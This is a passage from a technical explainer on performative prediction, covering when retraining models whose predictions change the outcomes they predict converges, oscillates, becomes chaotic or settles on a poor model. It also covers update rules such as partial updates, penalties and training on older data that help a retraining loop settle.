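If the model has finitely many parameters, retraining converges to one stable point from every starting model exactly when the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The eigenvalues are the factors by which A stretches or shrinks the directions that it does not mix with others, and complex eigenvalues also involve rotation. If the spectral radius is 1 or more, an error in the corresponding direction never dies out. If it is below 1, Aᵗ tends to zero, because the t-th root of the size of Aᵗ tends to the spectral radius. With a single parameter, the condition is |a| < 1, which is the same as ρ < 1. With several parameters, ρ can be much larger than the spectral radius, and then the error may grow before it shrinks.

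Suppose a bank predicts default rates for large firms and for the small firms that supply them. Each point of predicted default raises a group's own default rate by half a point, through higher interest. Each point predicted for the large firms also makes them cut their orders, which adds two points to their suppliers' default rate. Predictions for the small firms don't affect the large ones. With the small firms listed first, A has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so retraining converges. But ε, the largest factor by which A can lengthen a change in the model, and ρ are both 2.12.

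The table starts with the prediction for large firms one point too high and the prediction for small firms exactly right.

| Round | Error for small firms | Error for large firms | Overall size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

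The error doubles in the first round because the mistake about large firms adds twice its size to the mistake about small firms. The mistake about small firms doesn't affect the one about large firms, so the large-firm mistake halves each round and the small-firm mistake eventually shrinks toward zero too. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 16 rounds, compared with 10 for a single prediction with a = 0.5.

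ρ is large partly because of the choice of units. If the bank measures default among small firms in units of ten points, the rows of A become (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.5), and ρ falls to 0.61. This change does not affect retraining, because the mean minimises squared loss in either unit. An operator who finds ρ above 1 should therefore try rescaling before concluding that convergence is not guaranteed.

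The operator has to estimate A to find the spectral radius. Three successive models are enough for one parameter, but d parameters need at least d + 2 models, and the changes between successive models must point in different directions. Estimating a separate slope for each group, as in the previous section, is not enough. Between rounds 1 and 2, for example, the prediction for small firms doesn't change, so its estimated slope is 0 and it seems to have settled, although it is still two points too high. Estimating all of A is impractical for a model with thousands of parameters, so the condition is most useful when a few groups or predictions account for most of the feedback. If the response is curved, the derivative of G at the stable point replaces A, and the condition guarantees convergence only from models that start close enough to that point.

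### Predictions instead of parameters

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because their loss is not convex in the parameters and γ is not positive. The parameters are also an odd thing to measure, because two networks with different weights can make identical predictions, and borrowers or drivers respond to the predictions.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore makes the distribution depend on the prediction function f. It measures the distance between two models by the average squared difference in their predictions on a base population, which is the population before deployment. The loss now has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is with γ = 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction must also stay below a bound M, which is easy to satisfy when predictions have a limited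 range.

In exchange, the theorem demands more of the population. It replaces the Wasserstein distance with the χ² divergence, which compares the probabilities p and p′ that two distributions give to each data point:

χ² = ∫ (p′(z) − p(z))² / p(z) dz.

The χ² divergence between the data distributions that two models lead to must be at most ε_χ times the squared distance between the models. It is infinite if one model leads to data that were impossible under the other. Suppose delays on a road always lie between 1 and 5 minutes, and a new forecast makes every delay half a minute longer. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5, but the χ² divergence is infinite because delays above 5 minutes previously had probability zero. Deployment must also not make any kind of case too rare. It is enough that no kind of case becomes more than C times rarer than in the base population.

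Under these assumptions retraining shrinks the distance between predictions by a factor of at most

√(C × ε_χ) × M/γ.

If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique set of stable predictions, provided the class of models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models is also in the class. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class. For these networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error: if twice the factor is below 1, retraining converges only to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how closely the network can approximate the true average outcome for each kind of case. The conference version of their paper didn't make this distinction, and an erratum there refers readers to the corrected theorem.

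The stricter distance is necessary. In a counterexample that meets the other conditions, every case has the same feature value x = εs, where s is the deployed slope. A candidate model with slope r predicts (r/ε)x = rs. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, so a refit chooses r = 3.75/s. Starting from a slope of 1.5, retraining alternates between 2.5 and 1.5, however small the Wasserstein sensitivity is.

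Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the factor for convex classes by measuring the difference between models on the data that the deployed model induces. They also proved that the new rate is the best possible under its assumptions, although training on data from earlier rounds can relax the condition slightly. Both theorems assume that every refit finds the best model in the class, which ordinary neural network training does not ensure. An operator with a neural network should at least compare the predictions of successive versions on a fixed set of cases, because the weights can change between fits even when the predictions do not.

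### Simulations

In all the simulations that follow, the experimenters invented the distribution maps by taking a fixed dataset or artificial data and adding a formula for how people respond to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a full distribution map from real deployments. The simulations can therefore test how conservative the theorems are, but not provide an estimate of ε for a real bank.

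The credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues started from 18,357 loan applicants in a public dataset. Applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. To look safer, each moved these features by −ε times the model's weights, which didn't change their true chance of default. The bank refitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which gave γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem covers only values of ε below about 0.027, and the only such value in the experiment was 0.01.

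Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small, including at some values above the theorem's limit, and diverged when ε was large. Taking a single gradient step per round also converged for small ε, although none of the values met the stricter condition that Perdomo and colleagues had proved for that method. So the conditions are stricter than necessary, at least for this kind of response, and they are hard to meet. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 a weight of 1 makes an applicant change a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. It seems plausible that an applicant would respond to a bank's scoring rule by changing a feature by half a standard deviation. With the same weight, that would put ε at nearly 20 times the limit. One run used a far larger value, ε = 80, at which a weight of only 0.1 moves a feature by eight standard deviations.

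Cyffers and colleagues simulated classifiers on artificial data in which the disfavoured group moved towards the favoured one in response to the model. Full retraining diverged in every setting once the feedback was more than negligible, so they left it out of their main comparison. Their results may differ from those of the credit simulation partly because the credit simulation penalised large weights. Cyffers and colleagues mention such a penalty only for a version of gradient descent, and without one, logistic loss has no fixed positive γ over an unlimited range of parameters.

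Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theorem with a small neural network on the same credit data. They had to change how applicants respond, because moving every applicant to a new point would make the χ² divergence infinite. In their simulation, the bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk and δ is a constant. A rejected applicant then replaces their changeable features with those of another applicant chosen at random. With this response, the factor for convex classes is (1 − δ)/δ, and the condition for neural networks requires δ above about 0.67.

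The reported simulation results at δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 are in line with the theory, which guarantees convergence near the stable predictions only for the two largest values. But at δ = 0.7, the bank rejects 70% of applicants whose predicted risk is zero. Few banks do this, so the guarantee applies to an unrealistic version of lending. The theory doesn't establish whether retraining converges at the more realistic value of 0.1, where the factor is 9.

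The 2026 study by ICLR Blogposts also trained a neural network on the credit data, but with gradient steps instead of full retraining. The gradient of the loss on the data that results from deploying the network fell to zero, which the study takes as convergence to a stable point. For a neural network, this is weaker than stability under full retraining, because a complete refit on the same data might still find a different model with a lower loss.

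## Recognising oscillation, divergence and bad fixed points

An operator who keeps every deployed model can often tell that retraining is going wrong from the changes between one model and the next. In the one-number example, each change is *a* times the previous one. The table starts from θ = 0 with μ = 3.

| a | Models deployed | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0, 3, 1.5, 2.25 | +3, −1.5, +0.75 | Oscillates and settles at 2 |
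| −1 | 0, 3, 0, 3 | +3, −3, +3 | Alternates forever |
| −2 | 0, 3, −3, 9 | +3, −6, +12 | Swings more and more widely |
| 0.5 | 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 | +3, +1.5, +0.75 | Approaches 6 from one side |
| 1.5 | 0, 3, 7.5, 14.25 | +3, +4.5, +6.75 | Runs away in one direction |

The two diverging cases also have stable points, at 1 for a = −2 and at −6 for a = 1.5, but retraining moves away from them.

Real outcomes have limits, so changes can't keep growing for long. A default rate can't exceed 100% and a delay can't be negative. Near such a limit, a self-negating loop usually turns into a regular cycle, and a self-reinforcing loop usually settles near an extreme. The growing changes then appear only early in the log, so an operator who looks at the last few versions of a self-reinforcing model may see no problem.

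### A response that jumps

Suppose an app forecasts how full a car park will be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every driver goes there if the forecast is at most 0.5. A forecast of 0 fills the car park and a forecast of 1 empties it, so full retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. This is Perdomo and colleagues' example, introduced earlier, of an outcome that jumps at a threshold.

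No stable point exists here. Whatever forecast the app deploys, the car park ends up either full or empty, so a refit can only return 1 or 0, and deploying either one produces the other. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument fails because the response is not continuous. It jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 0.5, so its graph never meets the diagonal.

The loss is a useful warning sign in this case. Each refit matches the latest data perfectly, with a squared error of 0, and then has a squared error of 1 once deployed, which is the worst possible. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25, and it is the performative optimum. But retraining would abandon it immediately. (A stable mixture does exist, so the app could escape the cycle by choosing its forecast at random.)

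### A smooth response that cycles

Drivers probably don't all have the same tolerance for a crowded car park. Suppose the share of drivers who come falls smoothly as the forecast rises, so that full retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 1/(1 + exp(s(θ(t) − 1/2))).

The number s measures how alike the drivers are. At a very large s, nearly all of them switch at 0.5, as in the threshold example.

A forecast of 1/2 brings half the drivers, so 1/2 is a stable point for every s. If R is the share that comes, the slope of the response is −sR(1 − R). It is steepest at R = 1/2, where it equals −s/4. Under squared loss, β and γ are both 1, so ρ is s/4. Retraining therefore converges from any start when s is below 4. When s is above 4, a small deviation from 1/2 grows under retraining.

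| Round | s = 2 | s = 8 | s = −8, start above 1/2 | s = −8, start below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.310 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.502 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.022 |

At s = 8 the forecasts end up alternating between about 0.02 and 0.98. The slope at both values is only −0.17, so two rounds of retraining shrink a small departure from the cycle by a factor of about 36. Neither waiting nor making a small correction to one of the forecasts will stop the oscillation.

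Perdomo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a more realistic model, their credit-scoring simulation. When they reran it with only two features, the bank's successive models oscillated if applicants responded strongly.

If raising a single-number forecast always lowers the next one, retraining can't produce a cycle longer than two rounds. Such a decreasing response reverses the order of any two forecasts, and applying it twice restores the order. So if the forecast is higher in round 2 than in round 0, it is at least as high in round 4 as in round 2. The forecasts in even rounds can therefore move in only one direction, as can those in odd rounds. Neither sequence can return to a value it has left, which rules out longer cycles. If the forecasts have a limited range and the response is continuous, both sequences converge, either to the same stable point or to the two values of a cycle.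 An increasing response preserves the order at every step, so it produces no cycles.

### Longer cycles and chaos

With a single parameter, a longer cycle requires a response that rises in some places and falls in others. For example, an app might predict the share θ of a restaurant's seats that will be taken. People take a low prediction as a sign of bad food and a high one as a sign of a long queue. If the actual share is 4θ(1 − θ), then a prediction of one half fills the restaurant and a prediction of 0 or 1 empties it.

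Starting from 0.15, retraining gives 0.51, 0.9996 and 0.0016. These four numbers are enough to establish chaos, by a theorem that Li and Yorke proved in 1975. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) applies the theorem to automated bidding and states its condition, which is that a continuous response takes some point up twice in a row and then back to its starting value or lower. The theorem then guarantees cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths never settle into a cycle. Any two of these paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart.

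Such a loop cannot be predicted far ahead in practice. If the restaurant app starts at 0.151 instead of 0.150, the ninth retraining gives 0.02 instead of 0.30. The log looks like noise, but in a plot of each model against its predecessor, chaotic models lie on a curve, here an arch, whereas noise produces a scattered cloud.

The update rule can also create the turning point. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied models with two weights that must be non-negative and add up to 1, so that one number p describes the whole model. Outcomes move against the prediction with strength L. The operator doesn't refit fully, but multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that depends on its gradient and on a learning rate η, and then rescales. In their simulation the stable point is 0.7 and the update is

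p(t+1) = p(t)/(p(t) + (1 − p(t))exp(α(p(t) − 0.7))), where α = 20η(1 + L).

The models converged at small learning rates and were chaotic at L = 14 and η = 0.05. The slope of the update at 0.7 is 1 − 0.21α, so at L = 14 the stable point attracts nearby models only if η is below about 0.032. At η = 0.05, α is 15 and the update has turning points near p = 0.07 and p = 0.93. Full retraining on the same problem would give 0.7 − 14(p − 0.7), cut off at 0 and 1. This never rises as p increases, so the models would alternate between 0 and 1 instead of becoming chaotic.

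Piliouras and Yu also proved that, at any fixed learning rate, chaos appears once L is large enough. L adds up the influence of separate operators who predict the same outcome, so a market of cautious operators could become chaotic even if each would converge alone. However, larger steps don't always make the dynamics less regular. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) analyses a learning rule in games that also acquires a turning point once the step is large enough, and finds ranges of step size that produce regular cycles between ranges that produce chaos.

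With two or more parameters, long cycles can occur even when the response is linear. Suppose that raising the prediction for group 1 raises outcomes in group 2 by the same amount, while raising the prediction for group 2 lowers outcomes in group 1 by the same amount. An error of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0). The errors for group 1 alone are 1, 0, −1, 0, which could not happen if its outcomes depended only on its own prediction and steadily rose or fell with it. A stateful population can produce the same effect, because its state acts as an additional variable.

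### End points that depend on the start

With the sign of s reversed, the car park formula describes an event that people want to attend if they expect a crowd. At s = −8, retraining from 0.6 leads to 0.98 and retraining from 0.4 leads to 0.02, as the last two columns of the table show. The value 0.5 also fits the definition of a stable point, since a refit returns it unchanged, but the slope there is 2, so any error doubles at first. This unstable point separates the starts that lead up from those that lead down.

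Each of these logs eventually looks healthy. The changes grow at first, but they shrink from the third round on and never alternate in sign. An operator can discover the other end point only by using a different starting point, for example by comparing branches or regions that began with different models.

The set of starts that lead to a given end point is its region of attraction. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, give an example in which the outcome is 1 with probability p(θ) and 0 otherwise. The probability is 0 for θ at or below 0, is 1 for θ at or above 1, and in between is

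p(θ) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (θ − 1)²)).

Both 0 and 1 are stable points with zero loss. The curve crosses the diagonal at about 0.23, so models that start below 0.23 end at 0 and those that start between 0.23 and 1 end at 1.

With many parameters nobody can simply read off the boundary. Dong and colleagues therefore prove a condition under which a start is safe, for an operator who takes small gradient steps instead of refitting fully. Let J(θ) be the loss of θ on the data it induces. Its gradient has two parts: h, the effect of changing the model on fixed data, and g, the effect of the data's response. Retraining follows −h and ignores g, so along its path

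dJ/dt = −∇J·h = −‖∇J‖² + ∇J·g.

The first term always lowers the loss, but the second may raise it. Suppose that at every distance d up to r from a local minimum of J, ‖∇J‖ lies between md and Md, and ‖g‖ is at most κd. Then dJ/dt is at most −(m² − κM)d², which is negative if κ is below m²/M, so J minus its value at the minimum is a Lyapunov function. If this difference lies between cd² and Cd², the models converge to the minimum from any start within √(c/C) × r of it. If g doesn't vanish at the minimum, the theorem guarantees only that the models come close, provided that g is small enough there.

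The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the one-number example it holds only for a below 0.5, although small steps converge for every a below 1. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that its constants are hard to check in practice, so the condition is more useful for explaining why two starts diverge than for certifying a real start.

An earlier version of the work in *Which Echo Chamber?*, by Dong and Ratliff, contains a hiring simulation. Applicants belong to group 0 or group 1, and productivity doesn't depend on the group. A company sees a noisy measure of productivity, decides whom to hire with a linear classifier, and updates the classifier on 100 new applicants each round. If group 1 makes up less than 30% of hires, fewer of its members apply in the next round, and if it makes up more than 30%, more apply, until the group is half the pool. For example, when 20% of hires come from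 group 1, its share of the next pool falls by 0.6 percentage points.

Group 1 starts at 30% of applicants. After 300 rounds, its members were still applying if the initial classifier had favoured them, but few were left if it had disfavoured them. The classifier learned to ignore group membership in both runs, so someone who checked only the logged models would see two runs that converged on much the same fair rule. The loss of group 1 applicants is visible only in the record of who applies. Although this is a toy model and the applicants' response is invented, it gives operators a sound reason why they should log the population as well as the model.

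### Why a stable point can be hard to find

When feedback is too strong for full retraining, switching to another algorithm may not help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable point is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but knowing that a solution exists doesn't give a fast way to find it. An example is a huge network of one-way roads in which every junction has at most one road in and one road out. A traveller who starts at a junction with a road out but no road in can never return to a junction already visited, so they must eventually reach one with no road out. That junction is the solution, but the route may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit. A PPAD-complete problem is among the hardest in the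 class, because an efficient method for it would solve all the others efficiently too, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a game. Anagnostides and colleagues consider such a method unlikely.

The proof disguises a hard problem as retraining. Let T be any smooth enough map whose fixed point is hard to find, and imagine a population whose mean outcome is

(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. Under squared loss, a refit returns exactly this value, and it equals θ only where T(θ) = θ. The stable points are therefore the fixed points of T. If T stretches distances by at most K, then ρ is at most 1 + λK, which is as close to 1 as one likes. The price of a small λ is precision. Retraining moves the model by only λ times the distance between θ and T(θ), so a model that hardly changes may still be far from solving the original problem.

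This is why the hardness threshold depends on the accuracy required. A model is τ-stable if, to first order, no other model would lower the loss on the current data by more than τ. Finding one is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for τ = 0.001. Efficient methods do exist for ρ in a narrow band above 1, but the band narrows as τ decreases. When ρ is at most 1, Farina and Perdomo can compute a single stable model by averaging a stable mixture.

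The result holds even for squared loss and a mean that responds linearly. Without limits on the parameters, the stable point is the solution of the linear equations θ = μ + Aθ. Limits, such as a requirement that each parameter lie between 0 and 1, make the problem difficult because finding the stable point then involves working out which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

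Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that if a method learns about the population only by deploying models and refitting, the number of refits it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

Some systems with strong feedback can still reach a stable point. The theorem implies that no efficient method is likely to work on all problems with ρ above 1, but the hard ones are contrived. The bank that predicts default for large and small firms has ρ = 2.12, yet full retraining converges. With one parameter and a continuous response, bisection finds a stable point at any ρ. In the car park with s = 8, where ρ is 2, 83% of drivers come when the forecast is 0.3 and 17% come when it is 0.7. The stable point must therefore lie between the two forecasts, and each further deployment halves the interval.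 In the standard model of applicants who game a classifier, the complexity of finding a stable point is an open question, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this problem may be easier than the general one.

### Converging to a poor model

A loop can also pass every test of convergence and settle on a model with a high loss. Perdomo and colleagues bound how far the stable point can be from the performative optimum:

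‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

Here L_z is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. Let D be the distance between θ_S and θ_O. The proof compares the two models on the data that θ_S induces. By strong convexity, the loss of θ_O on those data is higher than that of θ_S by at least (γ/2)D². Evaluating θ_O on the data it induces itself can lower its loss by at most L_z εD. Since θ_O is the optimum, its loss on its own data is no higher than the loss of θ_S on its own data, so this reduction must be at least as large as the gap. So (γ/2)D² is at most L_z εD, which gives the bound.

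The bound is reassuring only if L_z is small. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem in which retraining converges to the worst available model. In business terms, suppose a firm makes θ units of a product (at most 10) and sells each at price z, for a profit of θz − θ²/2. The product is worth more when more people have it, so the price is 0.75θ. Retraining takes the last price as given and sets θ equal to it.

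| Round | Units made | Price | Profit expected at refit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | – | 25 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.63 | 28.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 5.63 | 4.22 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 3.16 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

At each refit, the model predicts a higher profit than the last round's, but the actual profit after deployment is lower. Actual profit is 0.25θ², so the firm did best at 10 units, and retraining moves θ towards zero, the worst choice. Since ρ is 0.75, the convergence theorem applies in full. The same thing happens in this problem for any ρ between 0.5 and 1, and a larger range for θ can make the profit lost to retraining arbitrarily large. The bound on the distance is 15 units, which is uninformative because θ can't exceed 10. An operator can catch this failure by comparing the loss predicted at each refit with the loss measured after deployment.

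That objective is profit, but ordinary prediction error can produce a gap too. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, extend the one-number example so that the prediction changes the spread of outcomes as well as their mean. Let the mean be μ + aθ, with a below 1, and the standard deviation σ₀ + σθ. The stable point is still μ/(1 − a), because a refit looks only at the mean. Its loss exceeds the loss at the optimum by a fraction

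σ²/(1 − a)².

When σ is 0, the stable point and the optimum coincide, as they did for the traffic forecast. When the spread responds, self-reinforcing feedback widens the gap between them. With σ = 0.5, the excess is 11% for a = −0.5 and 100% for a = 0.5.

Suppose a courier company quotes delivery times, and its drivers plan more loosely when the quote is long. If the quote is θ hours, deliveries take 3 + 0.5θ hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining settles on a quote of 6 hours. Deliveries then take 6 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the loss is 8. The optimal quote is 2 hours. Deliveries then take 4 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the loss is 4.

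Customers would get their parcels sooner at the optimum, but the company would miss its quoted time by two hours on average. Whether that is better depends on what the quote is for. If customers plan their day around it, the company may reasonably prefer the stable model despite its higher loss.

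## Choosing an update rule that settles

When full retraining oscillates or diverges, an operator can keep collecting the same data and change how the next model depends on them. The operator can move only partway to the refitted model, penalise large predictions, train on older data as well, or pick at random among several models. Which of these works depends largely on the sign of the feedback.

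### Moving part of the way

Suppose the operator refits as usual but moves only a fraction η of the way from the current model to the refit. In the one-number example the refit is μ + aθ(t), so

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + η[μ + aθ(t)].

The stable point stays where it was, since the refit there equals the current model. Each round multiplies the distance from it by

1 − η(1 − a).

The models converge when this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a below 1 and η below 2/(1 − a).

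If each extra minute of forecast delay on a road cuts the true mean delay by 1.2 minutes (a = −1.2) and μ = 3.3, the stable forecast is 3.3/2.2 = 1.5 minutes. Retraining converges to it for any η below about 0.91.

| Round | Forecast, full retraining | Forecast, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.495 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1.5005 |

At a = 1.2 the factor is 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every positive η. A shorter step helps when a is negative because the refit moves in the right direction but overshoots the stable point, which lies between the current model and the refit. When a is above 1, the refit moves away from the stable point, and so does a shorter step toward the refit. If μ = 3 and a bank starts by predicting a default rate of 1%, full retraining gives 4.2% and then 8.0%, while moving halfway gives 2.6% and then 4.4%. The smaller steps only slow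 the divergence, and might make the loop look more stable than it is.

When a is between 0 and 1, a full refit stops short of the stable point, so partial updates only slow convergence. At a = 0.5, moving halfway to the refit each round takes about eight rounds to cut the error tenfold, compared with four for full refits.

Partial updates also work on some of the curved and multi-parameter examples from the previous section. In the car park with s = 8, full retraining ended up alternating between 0.02 and 0.98. Moving halfway gives 0.60, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.49. It converges to 0.5 from any start because the response has a slope between −2 and 0, so averaging it with the current forecast gives a slope between −0.5 and 0.5. With several parameters and an affine response, a small enough η works if every eigenvalue of A has a real part below 1. The four-round cycle between two groups meets this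 condition, and moving halfway shrinks its error by about 30% a round.

### Penalising large predictions

A penalty can tame the self-reinforcing feedback that partial updates can't. Add (δ/2)θ² to the loss ½(z − θ)², where the operator chooses δ. If the mean outcome is m, the slope of the average loss is θ − m + δθ, which is zero at θ = m/(1 + δ). Since m is μ + aθ(t), retraining becomes

θ(t+1) = [μ + aθ(t)]/(1 + δ).

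Each round now multiplies the error by a/(1 + δ). Hardt proves that retraining converges from every starting point if and only if |a| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for feedback of any strength. For example, at a = 1.2, setting δ = 1.4 halves the error each round.

The penalty also moves the end point to μ/(1 + δ − a). For the bank with μ = 3 and a = 1.2, the predictions settle at 2.5%, but 6% of borrowers then default. The gap remains because the penalised refit always equals the mean outcome divided by 1 + δ. A bank that set its interest rates from such a model would lose money.

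This may not matter for a recommender system, which needs only the right order. Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. In the one-number example this is μ, and with many cases it is a function μ(x). If a is the same for every case, the penalised predictions settle at μ(x)/(1 + δ − a), so they put the cases in the same order as the signal does.

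Suppose viewers would watch video A for one minute and video B for two without the platform's influence. Each predicted minute gives a video enough prominence to add three minutes of viewing, so a = 3. The platform starts by wrongly predicting 8 minutes for A and 0 for B. Without a penalty, A's lead nearly triples every round. With a penalty of δ = 5, the lead shrinks, the fifth retraining puts B ahead by 0.65 to 0.57, and the predictions settle at 0.67 for B and 0.33 for A. B ends up ahead even though the model's influence is much stronger than viewers' own preference, because that influence only reinforces the last model's predictions, while the preference favors B in every round.

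An operator who wants the original stable point can calculate it from the penalised one:

θ_S = θ_δ × (1 + δ − a)/(1 − a).

On the road with a = −1.2, a penalty of δ = 1.4 moves the forecast to 3.3/3.6, or 0.92 minutes, and multiplying by 3.6/2.2 recovers the stable point of 1.5 minutes. At a = 1 there is no stable point to recover. Above 1 the formula still gives a result, but it is of little use. For the two videos it gives −0.5 minutes for A and −1 for B, which are impossible watch times and in the wrong order. When feedback is this strong, it is better to keep the penalised model.

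Hardt's result assumes that the mean outcome responds linearly to the prediction, but little else. The mix of cases may change in any way with the model, as long as no kind of case appears or disappears, because a flexible enough model fits each kind separately. If the log-odds of default instead respond linearly to the predicted log-odds, refitting with logistic loss gives the same recursion in log-odds. However, Hardt proves this version without a penalty, so it gives no guarantee when feedback is strong.

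The ranking result is more fragile because it requires the same feedback for every case. If a is 5 for video A and 0 for video B, a penalty of δ = 5 still makes retraining converge, but to 1 minute for A and 0.33 for B. Video A is worse but ranks higher because its audience responds more to prominence.

If only the order of the predictions matters, the platform can instead rescale them to a fixed size after every refit. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the stable signal for any uniform a that isn't negative, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. The platform doesn't need to know a to choose a penalty. If the signal has size α and the deployed predictions have size 1, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most a/(α + a). When a = 9 and α = 1, this bound is 0.9, so reducing the tangent tenfold could take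 22 rounds.

### How large a penalty to use

Most software penalises the model's weights instead of its predictions. With uncorrelated features, a weight penalty λ acts on a feature of variance v like a prediction penalty of λ/v, so it restrains low-variance features the most. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, derive the best such penalty for a linear model whose feedback is below 1 on every feature. They evaluate the final model on the population as it would be without the model's influence, and find that the best penalty is roughly proportional to the average feedback strength.

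In the one-number example, setting δ = a changes the end point from μ/(1 + δ − a) to μ, the outcome without any influence from the model. In the lending example with μ = 3 and a = 0.5, the bank would then predict a default rate of 3% instead of 6%, although 4.5% of its borrowers would default. This is an improvement if the bank wants to know how risky its applicants are, but not if it wants to know how many of them will default under its own terms.

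A single penalty can't match different feedback strengths exactly, but it can come close. Suppose a model has two standardised, uncorrelated features with feedback strengths of 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula of Cyffers and colleagues, the average squared relative error of the weights is 0.098 without a penalty and 0.010 with a penalty of 0.2.

For self-negating feedback, their best penalty is negative, so it rewards large weights and can prevent convergence. At a = −0.5, setting δ = −0.5 gives a factor of −0.5/0.5 = −1, so a loop that would settle without the penalty alternates forever. An operator with self-negating feedback would do better to use partial updates and correct the end point afterwards.

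Too strong a penalty can also eliminate the meaningful equilibria, as Anagnostides and colleagues warn. In the earlier example of an event that people attend only if they expect a crowd, a first forecast of 0.6 led to an attendance of 98%. With δ = 1, the forecasts from the same start are 0.6, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.02, and the event ends up almost empty. The penalty has removed the well-attended outcome, so no starting forecast can lead to it.

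### Training on older data

An operator can also refit on a weighted mixture of past datasets, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. Khorsandi and colleagues call such methods affine risk minimizers. The stable points stay the same because, once the models stop changing, all the datasets in the mixture come from the same distribution.

The simplest version gives equal weight to the last two datasets. In the one-number example this means

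θ(t+1) = μ + a[θ(t) + θ(t−1)]/2,

which converges when a is between −2 and 1. At a = −1.2 the error shrinks by about 23% a round on average. Averaging the last n datasets extends the range to between −n and 1. Again the sign decides: the average of two oscillating models is close to the stable point, but the average of two models that are running away is simply an earlier point on the same path.

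Khorsandi and colleagues seek a general guarantee using the χ² version of the feedback ratio. The best possible threshold for this ratio is 1 when retraining uses only the latest data. Their theorem for retraining on the last two datasets raises the threshold to 2/√3 (about 1.155) when deployment hardly changes how common each kind of case is. The proof shows that each change in the model is at most 0.87 times the ratio times the larger of the previous two changes.

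That bound appears to be wrong for self-reinforcing feedback. Suppose every outcome is 1 or −1, predictions stay very close to 0, and the mean outcome is 0.9 times the prediction. The ratio is just over 0.9, so each change should be at most about 0.78 times the larger of the previous two. But in the recursion above, each change is eventually about 0.93 times the previous one and 0.87 times the one before that. Retraining on only the latest data converges faster, with a factor of 0.9. It is safer to expect older data to help only when the models oscillate.

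The possible gain from weighting past datasets is limited. For the original, Wasserstein-based ratio ρ, Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem in which no such weighting shrinks the error faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ. Each new dataset reveals only one more dimension of the problem, so reweighting the old ones can't reveal the rest.

Their credit-scoring simulation is more encouraging. They reused the applicant response from Mofakhami and colleagues' simulation and measured how much a model's loss changed when the population responded to it. Averaged over 500 runs, training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds, and the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows (four datasets, half the history and the full history) reduced the change further, but each increase helped less, while memory use and training time grew.

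Training on a long history also slows learning. Under squared loss, fitting to all past data equally is the same as a partial update with η = 1/t in round t. At a = 0.5, this method takes 32 rounds to reduce the error tenfold, while full retraining takes four. It also adapts slowly to outside changes such as roadworks or a recession, because old data count as much as new data.

### Randomising over several models

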